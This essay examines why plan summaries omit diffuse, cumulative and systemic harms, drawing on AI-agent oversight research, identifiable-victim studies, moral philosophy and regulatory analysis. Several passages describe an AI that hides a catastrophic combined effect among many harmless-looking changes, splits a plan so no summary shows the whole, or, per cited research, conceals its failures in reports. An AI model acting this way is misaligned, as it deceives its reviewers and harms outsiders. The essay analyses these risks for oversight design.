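# Why plan summaries omit diffuse, cumulative and systemic effects

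## Plan summaries and the effects they leave out

A plan summary is a short account of a proposed plan for its reviewer, the person or body that approves, changes or rejects it. Reviewers such as boards, ministers and planning officers rely on summaries because the full plan is too long to read or too technical to follow. This works as long as the summary contains whatever would change the reviewer's mind. Summaries tend to leave out small harms to very many people, effects that build up across separate projects, other people's reactions to the plan, and slow changes in how institutions work.

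People depend more heavily on summaries when they use AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that plan and carry out tasks with many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that humans cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points instead. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the assistant and the user first agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets out the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and gets six lines to confirm, covering flights, hotel, transfers, a $4,000 ceiling, the account to charge and a 24-hour deadline. Six lines are probably enough for that trip,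 but they would not be enough for a plan to reorganise a city's deliveries, which a more capable agent could well propose.

Approving a plan means little if its summary leaves out the effects that matter. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs adequate evidence, enough time to examine it, and both the power and a practical way to change what happens. Without these, approval becomes "largely formal". Showing the reviewer more may not solve the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

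Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that several treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent went on to do. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair flawed plans, but it did not align their trust with whether the outcome was right. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking wrong plans misled them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. The interview sample is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. The interviews and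 the simulation also both concern mistakes in the task itself, which users have more reason to look for than harm to outsiders.

### Kinds of effect

A direct effect is one that the plan itself causes at about the same time and place, such as drilling noise that keeps residents awake while a crew widens a road. A second-order effect is a consequence of a consequence. For example, the wider road makes the land beside it easier to reach, so shops open there. Third-order effects follow from second-order ones, as when the shops draw enough cars to clog the road again. Commercial development after highway construction is a standard example in *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, a handbook chapter from the US Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees federal environmental review.

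A diffuse harm is small for each person but affects many people, as when a bank redesigns its telephone menu and every caller waits another forty seconds.

A cumulative effect is the combined result of one action and other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. One household's well barely lowers the water table, but farms, homes and factories that all pump from the same aquifer can deplete it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), under *Cumulative impact*, described such effects as resulting from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time", wording that US agencies have spent years litigating. Cumulative effects are easy to confuse with diffuse ones, in which a single plan affects many people slightly.

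A systemic effect is a change in how a market, institution or ecosystem works, beyond the sum of harms to individuals. Bank runs are a familiar example. Suppose a bank closes and a thousand depositors lose $1,000 each. A government could make good the $1 million loss by repaying them. Now suppose the closure also frightens depositors elsewhere into emptying sound banks, and firms that never had an account at the first bank can no longer borrow to pay wages. Repaying the first bank's depositors would not undo that damage. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) takes a definition from the finance literature, by Kaufman and Scott, that draws the same contrast between breakdowns in an entire system and breakdowns in its parts.

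Hacker and colleagues apply the idea to software. If many firms rely on one leading language model and its outputs are biased, the same error appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. An applicant rejected by one employer's faulty filter can apply to another employer, but that doesn't help if every employer uses the same filter. They also complain, fairly, that people often assume they will recognize systemic risk when they see it, and they propose four criteria: the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual impacts, possible irreversibility, and the kind of interconnection that lets a failure cascade. The second criterion separates systemic effects from many cumulative ones. The handbook divides cumulative effects into additive and interactive. Pumping from an aquifer is additive, so anyone with all the meter readings could calculate the total. Pesticides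 that do more damage together than separately are interactive, so adding up their separate effects underestimates the damage.

### Why the large effect can miss the list

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a summary can be accurate in every line and still omit the largest consequence.

Suppose a planner has a complete list of a plan's effects and room in the summary for *k* of them. Each effect touches *n* people, has a size *s* for each of them, and occurs with probability *p*. It also has an ease of attribution *a*, between 0 and 1, which stands for how readily an observer could trace it to the plan. The planner keeps the *k* effects with the highest score, where

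score = *s* × *p* × *a*

whereas what the reviewer ought to care about, at least to a first approximation, is

importance = *n* × *s* × *p*.

The number of people appears only in the importance, and the ease of attribution only in the score. Take two effects, A and B, and let *r* be the expected size of A for one person divided by the expected size of B for one person (that is, *s* × *p* for A over *s* × *p* for B). A beats B to a place in the summary when *r* is greater than *a*(B)/*a*(A). B is nonetheless the more important of the two when *r* is less than *n*(B)/*n*(A). So the two rankings part whenever

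*a*(B)/*a*(A) < *r* < *n*(B)/*n*(A).

The gap between those limits widens as B reaches more people and as it gets harder to trace. If every effect had the same ratio of *n* to *a*, the rankings would be identical and a short summary would omit only the least important effects.

For example, a delivery firm might propose to let its vans stop in the traffic lane instead of looking for parking. The plan would save the firm $40 million a year, but it would also delay 5 million residents by 30 seconds on each of 250 days. The delays add up to 37.5 billion seconds, or about 10.4 million hours, worth about $156 million at $15 an hour. Yet each resident would lose only a little over two hours in the year, or about $31. The ranking will also include two other effects: 60 parking attendants would lose $20,000 each, and 200 households near a new depot would each suffer $1,500 worth of noise. All of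 these effects are assumed to be certain, so *p* is 1 throughout.

| Effect | Number affected | Size for each | Ease of attribution | Score | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving to the firm | 1 | $40 million | 1 | 40,000,000 | $40 million |
| Lost jobs | 60 | $20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | $1.2 million |
| Noise at the depot | 200 | $1,500 | 0.9 | 1,350 | $0.3 million |
| Delay to residents | 5 million | $31 | 0.2 | 6 | $156 million |

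The summary has room for three items, so the planner reports the saving, the jobs and the noise. The reviewer sees a $40 million gain against $1.5 million of harm and approves the plan, although the summary leaves out an effect nearly four times as large as the gain.

The result doesn't depend on the exact figures. If every resident could trace the delay to the firm, so that *a* rose to 1, the score would rise from 6 to 31 and the delay would still come last. The value of time matters more, but residents' time would have to be worth less than about $3.84 an hour before the firm's saving exceeded the cost of the delay. Somebody might object that losing thirty seconds is no loss because nobody can do anything with so little time. That is a real dispute about how to value small harms, and a reviewer should get the chance to consider it.

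Ease of attribution matters more when a harm is severe but slow. The handbook gives exposure to carcinogens as an example of a delayed effect. The illness may be as bad for the person who gets it as anything in the plan, but it appears years later and has other possible causes, so *a* is close to zero. The handbook says direct effects remain the most important to decision-makers, "in part because they are more certain". This is consistent with a score of this kind, although it is the agency's judgement and not a measurement.

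The model makes summaries look better than they are, for two reasons. First, its formula for importance adds up effects on individuals, so it can't properly include systemic effects. One can count the depositors, but not the loss of a working banking system. Second, the model covers only one plan at a time. The thousandth well has a low score, and it also has low importance because that well alone takes very little water, so even a planner who ranked effects perfectly by importance would leave out its effect.

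### Ten thousand small changes

*The Friendly AI Game*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that was running by March 2011, contains an early and extreme example of this second weakness. Readers proposed goals for an extremely capable AI, and other readers explained how each goal would end in disaster. A user named Alexandros proposed that the AI should do nothing its designer wouldn't approve of. The AI would contain an emulation of the designer, a working copy of that person's mind in software, and would have to submit every plan to it. Alexandros expected this check to catch even a plan that the AI had made deceptively complex to win approval.

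A user whose account is now anonymous answered with a thought experiment in which an AI plans to make ten thousand tiny changes to the world. Each looks harmless, but some combination of them would be catastrophic. A human can't take in the full list of predicted consequences, so the AI has to summarize it, and to do that it must know which details matter morally. The user concluded that an AI that knows this "is one that doesn't need the oversight".

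ArisKatsaris objected to the last step, arguing that the planner needs only a rough sense of what might matter and can leave the rest to the reviewer. A mechanic knows that a customer will care about a $200 repair bill without knowing whether the customer would rather have the $200 or the car. Similarly, a waitress mentions that the ice cream contains crushed peanuts in case the customer is allergic.

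The objection to the conclusion succeeds. An AI could know that a detail matters to someone without weighing it as they would or caring about it, so it could write an excellent summary and still need a reviewer. But the waitress has an easy case, because peanuts are a single ingredient that she can name. In the thought experiment, the effect that matters comes from a combination of changes rather than any single one. Ten thousand changes form 49,995,000 pairs, and a reviewer who spent one second on each pair, without sleep, would need about 19 months before starting on groups of three. Asking "in case" works only if someone has already worked out which combination to ask about.

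An AI that had worked out the combined result, however, could report in one sentence that the changes together cause a catastrophe, so length would not be an obstacle. The thought experiment therefore doesn't distinguish an AI that can't see the combined result from one that sees it but fails to point it out to the reviewer. (Whether very capable planners would foresee such results is a separate question.) Another participant, Mass_Driver, asked what counts as a "plan of action". If the AI submits its changes as ten thousand separate plans, there is no summary in which the combined result could appear. The user atucker suggested that people might do better to approve the rules by which the AI makes plans than the details of each plan. This avoids the arithmetic, but someone must still predict what the rules will produce.

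### Three reasons for an omission

A summary may omit an effect because the planner did not foresee it, foresaw it but left it out, or had no place for it in the format. These cases look the same to a reviewer.

OpenAI's sample record of an agreed scope of autonomy has no field for harm to people outside the conversation. Its fields cover the tools the assistant may use, constraints on those tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, and additional details in free text. The side effects that the document lists are also mostly direct and close to the user, such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files. OpenAI does tell the assistant to prefer approaches that disrupt non-users as little as possible, and a conscientious planner could put the delay to 5 million residents in the free-text field. But nothing in the record prompts the planner to do so, and a reviewer who finds every field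 filled in has no empty field to show that something is missing.

The planner in the delivery example was honest and left out the delay because the ranking put it last. A planner may also leave out an effect it foresaw because disclosing it would get the plan rejected. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. A longer summary or a better ranking rule would help with an honest planner, but with a dishonest one the reviewer needs a source of information that the planner doesn't control.

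A plan summary can't include effects that nobody predicted, even with a new field and a candid planner. Dealing with them requires better forecasting, or a plan that people can stop and reverse when unexpected effects appear.

It is often hard to tell afterwards which of these happened. The handbook describes a case that state coastal managers reported to the US General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, for a study published in 1991. An environmental impact statement for rerouting and expanding a highway had not considered that the project would cause growth exceeding the state's planning limits by 100 percent. The format probably doesn't explain the omission, since the federal rules listed "growth inducing effects" among the indirect effects that such a statement should cover. More likely, the drafters either failed to foresee the growth or decided not to mention it,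 and the statement would read the same in both cases. To find out, someone would have to see the drafters' working papers or ask them.

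## Small harms spread over many people

In the delivery example, the summary left out a delay valued at $156 million and instead included sixty lost jobs and some noise near a depot. That result came from an invented scoring rule, so the example's relevance depends on whether real readers and writers of summaries judge harms in a similar way.

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known reason to think that people overlook small harms spread over many others. He wrote that strangers will send many small donations to a six-year-old girl who needs a costly operation to live until Christmas, but hardly any of them will be moved to hear that, without a sales tax, hospitals will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise very slightly. The girl is an identified victim, while the patients are statistical victims, meaning people who will die but whom nobody can name in advance.

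Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, noted that such a girl differs from such patients in at least four ways. Donors know more about her. Without help she will certainly die, whereas the hospital deaths are a matter of probability. She is the whole group at risk, so saving her saves 100 percent of it. And she is already ill when people decide whether to help. The researchers tested each difference with pairs of short cases that had the same expected number of deaths, and asked people to rate how important it was to act in each case. The table shows the counts of their answers.

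| What differed | First case | Second case | First rated higher | Second rated higher | Rated equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured young secretary on her way to see her parents | An injured "person" | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Ten contaminated yogurts that will kill whoever ate them | A yogurt allergy likely to kill about ten | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group at risk | All 25 yearly deaths at one interchange | 25 of 50,000 yearly road deaths | 44 | 13 | 29 |
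| Timing | Someone already exposed to a pesticide | Someone about to be exposed | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Vividness, the explanation that friends and colleagues usually suggested to the researchers, made no significant difference. Certainty did, but not among a separate group who compared the two cases side by side. The share of the group at risk mattered in both groups of participants. In a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, it was the only one of the four explanations to show an effect, which was borderline (p < .06). Jenni and Loewenstein concede that people may have thought a scheme to end all deaths at one interchange was more believable, or better value, than one that prevents 25 deaths in 50,000.

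If the share is what counts, whoever writes the summary has a lot of influence by choosing the denominator. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of everybody. A diffuse harm usually has a very large denominator, so it looks tiny as a percentage even when the total is large.

### How strong the effect is

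The identified victim effect is smaller and less certain than early experiments suggested. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, removed every personal detail and still found people more willing to compensate others who had lost money if the losers had already been determined. But when other researchers pooled 41 studies of helping in a 2016 meta-analysis, they found an average correlation of .05 (95 percent interval .003 to .10), a correlation that accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people give. The average was .10 when the identified victim was a single person, and they found no sign of a benefit from identifying the members of a group.

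The effect may be even smaller than .05. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* that Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed those studies, found moderate evidence of publication bias, and estimated the effect at .002.

Maier's team also tried to replicate the best-known experiments, from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). *Sympathy and callousness* reported an identified victim effect, and also reported that people who learned about the bias gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. The replication found no identified victim effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed, with an effect size of 0.000.

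A 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov found that identifying a sick child raised giving, but identifying a group of eight did not. Majumder and colleagues repeated it with 1,835 Americans, after exclusions. Each participant read about one child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give towards a $500,000 drug. In the direct comparison with the original, neither identification nor the number of children had a detectable effect on giving. The $5 limit may have hidden an effect, since the average offer was about $3 and many people offered the full amount.

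This null result offers little reassurance about diffuse harm, because people offered about as much for eight children in danger as for one. Majumder and colleagues remark that one could read this as a failure to match resources to the size of the problem. A reviewer who doesn't prefer Schelling's girl can still overlook a delay to 5 million people if the reviewer's concern doesn't grow with the number affected.

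### Losing track of the number

Researchers call that failure insensitivity to scope. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found a version of it in which people judged saving the same number of lives to be a smaller benefit when more lives were at risk. When asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding, people also set a much higher minimum for a disease with more potential victims, although a life saved is presumably worth the same in either case. The researchers named this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the senses, which register a given change less well when the stimulus is already strong.

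This finding is also shaky. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, in *Numbing or sensitization?*, present the original question as a choice between saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 and saving 4,500 out of 250,000. According to FORRT's entry on *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, their results were mixed, and three attempts to repeat the first study found the opposite effect.

How a number is presented may matter more than its size. The blog Data Colada describes an experiment by Hsee and colleagues in which some people said how much they would give to help one needy child and others said how much they would give to help twenty. The two groups named almost the same sum, but people who answered both questions in turn offered more for the twenty. If this result holds up, a figure of 10.4 million hours will have little effect on a reviewer of the delivery plan unless there is a second figure to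 compare it with, such as the hours the drivers would save.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *scope insensitivity* doubts that this is a bias, because someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans from a gruesome death can't afford $1 million to save 100,000, even if the swans are worth that much. This is a good objection to studies that measure concern by what people would pay, but it doesn't excuse the same error in a plan reviewer, who isn't spending their own money and only has to judge which of two harms is larger.

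Charts are an obvious way to make a large number felt, and *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026) compared them with stories about individuals. Each of 460 people watched one of three videos, about five and a half minutes long, on hunger and displacement in Somalia. One used photographs and stories of individuals, another used charts and statistics, and the third was half and half. Viewers could then donate any part of a real $2 bonus. They gave $1.02 on average after the stories, $0.86 after the charts and $0.75 after the mixture. Only the gap between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that charts alone numb people. It does count against the common advice to combine statistics with individual stories. Donations are also an imperfect guide to what a reviewer would do, since a reviewer can judge a harm important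 without being moved to give money.

### Advisers and the people they mislead

The evidence so far is about readers, but writers decide what readers see. *More Affected = More Neglected* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2011) examines whether advisers take less care when their advice affects more people or people they can't identify.

In the first experiment, 171 people from Pittsburgh acted as advisers. Each saw a grid of 900 dots, 455 of them filled, and advised another participant, the estimator, on how many were filled. The estimator would see only nine of the dots and earn a $5 voucher for an answer within ten of the truth. Some advisers earned the same reward for the same accuracy. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned $5 if the estimator guessed too high and $10 if the guess was too high by 100. Half of the advisers learned the estimator's first name and age. The other half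 read only about "the estimator", who had not yet been chosen. Later, all the advisers gave a private best estimate. They could earn another $2 for accuracy and were assured that the estimator would never see it.

The second experiment used 160 students, all with the conflict of interest, and varied whether the adviser had one estimator or five. When there were five, the adviser's payment depended on one of them, chosen at random, so misleading five people paid no more than misleading one.

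| Adviser's situation | Average advice (truth: 455) | Average private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no conflict, unnamed recipient | 481 | 454 |
| First experiment, no conflict, named recipient | 473 | 477 |
| First experiment, conflict, unnamed recipient | 573 | 516 |
| First experiment, conflict, named recipient | 523 | 472 |
| Second experiment, conflict, one unnamed recipient | 573 | 492 |
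| Second experiment, conflict, one named recipient | 496 | 451 |
| Second experiment, conflict, five unnamed recipients | 588 | 501 |
| Second experiment, conflict, five named recipients | 592 | 516 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated least when advising one named person. Naming all five recipients in a group made no difference. In both experiments, the advisers who exaggerated least also rated their own advice worst. The other advisers' private estimates stayed too high even when accuracy would have earned them money. Sah and Loewenstein suspect that the bias is partly unconscious, but they allow that advisers may have been anchored by their own earlier exaggeration or wanted to look consistent.

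The statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern in the table suggests. In the first experiment, the test of whether naming the recipient mattered more to advisers with a conflict than to those without one was not significant (p = .23). The researchers relied instead on a planned comparison between named and unnamed recipients among the conflicted advisers (p = .03). In the second, the test of whether naming mattered more for one recipient than for five gave p = .048, or .07 without adjusting for the advisers' race. Reported empathy statistically accounted for the effect, but advisers reported it only after giving their advice, so some may have described their feelings in a way that fitted that advice.

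The setting also differs from a plan summary because the estimators both read the advice and lost money by it. A plan summary typically goes to one reviewer, whom the writer may know by name, while the losses fall on people who never see it. A writer might take great care not to mislead the reviewer about costs and deadlines but be careless about everyone else. The experiments don't suggest that an honest planner with nothing at stake would treat many people worse than one, because advisers without a conflict of interest gave much the same advice to named and unnamed recipients. Sah and Loewenstein propose asking advisers what they would recommend to one identified person before they advise a crowd, but they didn't test this.

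### Risks below the cut-off

Some rules exclude diffuse harms before the writer of a summary can judge whether they matter. Regulators have often treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as negligible, which is sensible for any one person. But if all of the roughly 330 million people in the United States faced such a risk, about 330 of them would get cancer because of it. Over an eighty-year lifetime, that is about four cases a year, far too few to detect in national cancer statistics.

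If a summary leaves out risks below a cut-off of *c* per person, it can omit up to *c* × *N* cases per hazard in a population of *N*. With a cut-off of one in a million, that is up to 330 cases in a country of 330 million people and a tenth of a case in a town of 100,000. A template with this cut-off may therefore work well for a local plan but badly for a national one, even when the planner follows the instructions. For a single hazard, 330 is roughly an upper limit, since regulators tend to estimate such risks on the high side and few hazards reach everyone equally. But a thousand hazards that each fall just below the cut-off could add up to 330,000 cases.

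Economists' standard correction is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. If people would pay $10 each to be rid of a one-in-a-million risk, the value is $10 ÷ 0.000001, or $10 million. US agencies have used somewhat higher figures in recent years. The value is what a million people would together pay to prevent one death among them, not what one person would accept in exchange for dying. If all 330 cancers were fatal, they would enter the analysis as a cost of $3.3 billion, which is hard to leave off a list, even though each person's share is still about $10.

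The method is still partly subject to the psychology it is meant to correct. Jenni and Loewenstein report that people will pay more than ten times as much to avoid a 10 percent chance of death as to avoid a 1 percent chance. An analyst who used these answers directly would put a lower price on a death when the risk is spread over many people than when it is concentrated on a few. Using one figure for every death avoids this, but a total in dollars may still hide a large loss to a few people.

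### Whether small harms add up

All these corrections assume that small harms to different people should be added together. Some philosophers deny this, and if they are right, leaving out the delay may not have been much of a mistake.

Derek Parfit argued for counting small harms in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is ignoring small chances. If each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing catastrophically, an engineer who ignores chances that small will soon have a catastrophe, given enough components and reactors. Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore effects because they are small or imperceptible. He imagined a thousand torturers who each used to torment one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a difference the victim could feel, but together the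 turns caused agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought the torturers obviously still act wrongly, either because imperceptible harms count or because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

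T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagined a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes while millions are watching. Scanlon says we should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's and viewers can't combine their complaints into a bigger one. Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that most people don't live by this kind of principle. A lower speed limit would save lives, but few people think society must impose one whatever the inconvenience. Most people therefore let a great many small inconveniences outweigh some deaths.

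Parfit's and Scanlon's cases conflict less than they first appear to. Each of Parfit's victims ends up in agony, although each torturer contributes only a little to it. Scanlon's viewers each lose only fifteen minutes of football. A one-in-a-million cancer risk imposed on 330 million people resembles Scanlon's case beforehand, because each person bears only a small burden. Afterwards, about 330 people have cancer, and each has a complaint at least as serious as Jones's. Scanlon's followers disagree over whether to judge such complaints before or after the outcome is known. If they should be judged afterwards, someone who opposes adding up small harms has as much reason as anyone to want the 330 cases in the summary.

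The delivery delay is like the interrupted football match in Scanlon's example, but his argument doesn't justify the plan, because the plan wouldn't spare anyone a harm like Jones's. It would impose half-minute delays on residents to save a firm $40 million, and the firm's shareholders have no special claim to have their gains added up when other people's losses are not.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a single contribution to a large harm makes any difference. Shelly Kagan argued in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) that it does, at least on average. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. A customer who buys one has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect is one chicken. Kagan thought the same reasoning applied to Parfit's torturers. If the victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, some turn of the switch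 must have changed the report, and any given turn might be that one.

Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that the boundary between pain and no pain may be vague, so that no single turn starts the pain even though the whole series plainly hurts. And if one turn does change what the victim says, that change need not be a harm large enough to make up for all the turns that changed nothing. A delivery firm can't use this puzzle as an excuse, since it plans all 5 million delays itself and is in effect turning every switch. A firm that adds one second to delays caused by hundreds of others is much closer to the position of Parfit's torturers.

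## Net-benefit totals that hide who is harmed

Net benefit is a plan's total estimated benefits minus its total estimated costs, with every effect valued in money. For the delivery plan, it is a loss of about $118 million a year, so calculating it would have kept the reviewer from making a mistake. Net benefit is therefore a good way to catch diffuse harm, but it fails when small gains to a great many people outweigh a grave loss to a few. With enough viewers, this rule would leave Scanlon's technician to suffer electric shocks, and a reviewer who saw only the total would not know about him.

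Nobody can work out the individual gains and losses from a net-benefit total alone. A plan that gives 400,000 people in a city $10 each has a net benefit of $4 million. So does one that gives them $25 each and costs sixty other people $100,000 each.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Ideally a plan would make someone better off and no one worse off, but almost every real plan harms somebody. *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses* (Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser, 2016) describes the usual alternative, a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 and 1940. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a plan is desirable if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. For a single plan, passing the test amounts to having a positive net benefit.

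Suppose a city wants to let lorries run at night along one street. Cheaper deliveries would be worth $100 to each of 100,000 households, while noise and fumes would cost each of 400 households on the route $15,000. The benefits total $10 million and the costs $6 million, so the net benefit is $4 million. If the city collected $60 from every household that gains, it could fully compensate the 400 households and still leave everyone else $40 better off. The plan passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the city could do this, even if the 400 households get nothing.

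The test also assumes that compensation costs nothing to arrange. If finding the losers and collecting the money cost more than $4 million, no scheme could leave everyone at least as well off as before, yet the plan would still pass.

### Weighting gains and losses by income

Suppose the city can choose between two streets. Lorries on East Street would serve prosperous suburbs and disturb poor households, and lorries on West Street would do the reverse. Either way, the same number of people would gain and the same number would lose, by the same amounts.

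Distributional weights are a way to tell these plans apart. They rest on the idea that an extra dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. A common formula for the weight on a household's gains and losses is

*w* = (median income / household's income)^*e*

where *e* sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. With *e* = 0 every dollar counts equally, which gives the ordinary net benefit. With *e* = 1 a dollar counts double for a household on half the median income. If the median is $60,000, households on $30,000 and $120,000 have weights of 2 and 0.5 when *e* is 1, and of about 2.64 and 0.38 when *e* is 1.4.

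| Plan | Winners | Losers | Net benefit | Weighted, *e* = 1 | Weighted, *e* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Street | 100,000 households on $120,000 gain $100 each | 400 households on $30,000 lose $15,000 each | $4 million | −$7 million | −$12.0 million |
| West Street | 100,000 households on $30,000 gain $100 each | 400 households on $120,000 lose $15,000 each | $4 million | $17 million | $24.1 million |

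The tie disappears, and East Street fails. It would fail for any *e* above about 0.37, so the city could reject it without settling the exact value. In other cases, the result depends on that value. If each household on East Street lost $5,000 instead of $15,000, the plan would pass by $1 million with *e* = 1 and fail by about $1.5 million with *e* = 1.4.

Weights of this kind correct for income but not for how heavily a loss falls on one household. If everyone in the city had the median income, every weight would be 1, and a $15,000 loss to one household would count the same as a $1 loss to each of 15,000 households. An analyst can count each further dollar of loss as more harmful than the last, but the plan would still pass. For a household that loses $15,000 of its $60,000 income in one year, this adjustment raises the counted loss only to about $17,300 with *e* = 1, or $18,300 with *e*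 = 1.4.

### How often analysts say who gains and who loses

Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser examined 24 major US health, safety and environmental regulations that the White House reviewed between October 2009 and September 2013. They picked only rules with estimates of both benefits and costs, so the analyses should have been among the more thorough ones. Three of them, all for air pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimated how reductions in the risk of death would be distributed across groups defined by features such as race, income and education. None of the 24 showed how costs would be distributed across groups. Agencies often just stated that a rule would not harm the health of children, minorities or the poor.

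Most of the analyses did divide the costs among industries and between large and small organisations. US law requires agencies to assess costs to small businesses and local governments, but not to households. Officials covered the categories they were given, as happens with OpenAI's record of an agreed scope of autonomy. Costs to people are also harder to trace, because a firm can respond to a rule by raising prices, cutting wages or accepting lower profits.

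In *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation*, Cecot and Hahn (2022) reviewed 187 US analyses from October 2003 to January 2021 and found only two that gave net benefits for a particular demographic group. About a fifth calculated some benefits by group, and about a fifth calculated some costs by group, but those groups were usually industries.

*How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 907 analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union between 2016 and 2020. Three gave net benefits for a subgroup. Two were American and appear to be the pair that Cecot and Hahn had already found, one for a rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands and one for its withdrawal. The third was a European study of limits on workers' exposure to carcinogens.

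The same researchers report that only 9 percent of US analyses discussed effects on demographic groups, but this probably understates the share because it counts every analysis they didn't read as having no such discussion. They started with 200 analyses, kept the 54 that put money values on both benefits and costs, and found 45 of those. Seventeen of the 45, or 38 percent, discussed effects on demographic groups.

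They also checked the first two years of the Biden administration, which had told agencies to pay more attention to equity. Eight of the 21 analyses they found discussed demographic groups, again 38 percent. Almost all of the eight now did so under the heading of environmental justice, but none gave a group's net benefit. So even from the thorough analyses, a reviewer could often learn that the agency had considered poor households, but almost never whether those households would benefit on balance.

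### Guidance in Washington and London

The gap exists despite decades of official instructions to provide this information. Since 2003, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, has told agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups. Robinson and colleagues point out that it gives very little guidance on how to do this.

The budget office proposed distributional weights in an April 2023 draft of its revised circular. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* confirms that the final version, issued that November, kept them after public comment. The office defended the weights partly by noting that Britain had used weighted analysis "for two decades". President Trump then ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025). Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office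 that reviews regulations, told E&E News in *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* that revoking it was "the right thing to do". The reversal removed the weights but left in force the older request for a separate account of winners and losers.

British practice is a weak precedent. Cecot and colleagues, who consulted the 2003 and 2022 editions of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising policies, report that it recommends weights with *e* = 1.3 and asks analysts to justify leaving them out. Yet they found weights in only five of 489 British analyses. Four of the five concerned energy-bill subsidies or minimum-wage rises, whose main purpose was to move money to poorer people. The 2018 analysis of energy subsidies multiplied gains by 5.3 for the poorest tenth of households and by 0.3 for the richest, but didn't show which households would pay for the subsidy.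 The researchers excluded public spending and taxation, which the Treasury controls, so weights may be more common there.

### Air pollution deaths without a price

In January 2026 the EPA went further and put no dollar value on the health benefits of cutting certain pollutants. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA (2026) said it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing ozone and PM2.5, the fine particles that can penetrate deep into the lungs. It would continue to estimate emissions in tons, but would not value their effects in money until it had enough confidence in its models. The agency did not renounce the value of a statistical life in general, but the analysis doesn't estimate deaths either. It gives only tons of pollution and a description of the diseases the pollution can cause.

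The EPA still gives costs in dollars. It expected the turbine rule to save operators between about $6 million and $87 million, depending on the discount rate and on how many efficient turbines they build. It also expected emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, to rise by 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and to be 15 to 296 tons lower by 2032. Those changes are small, and putting a dollar value on them might not have altered the decision. Other rules involve far larger sums. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* cites the EPA's estimates for its 2024 limit on fine particles: up to 4,500 premature deaths prevented and up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

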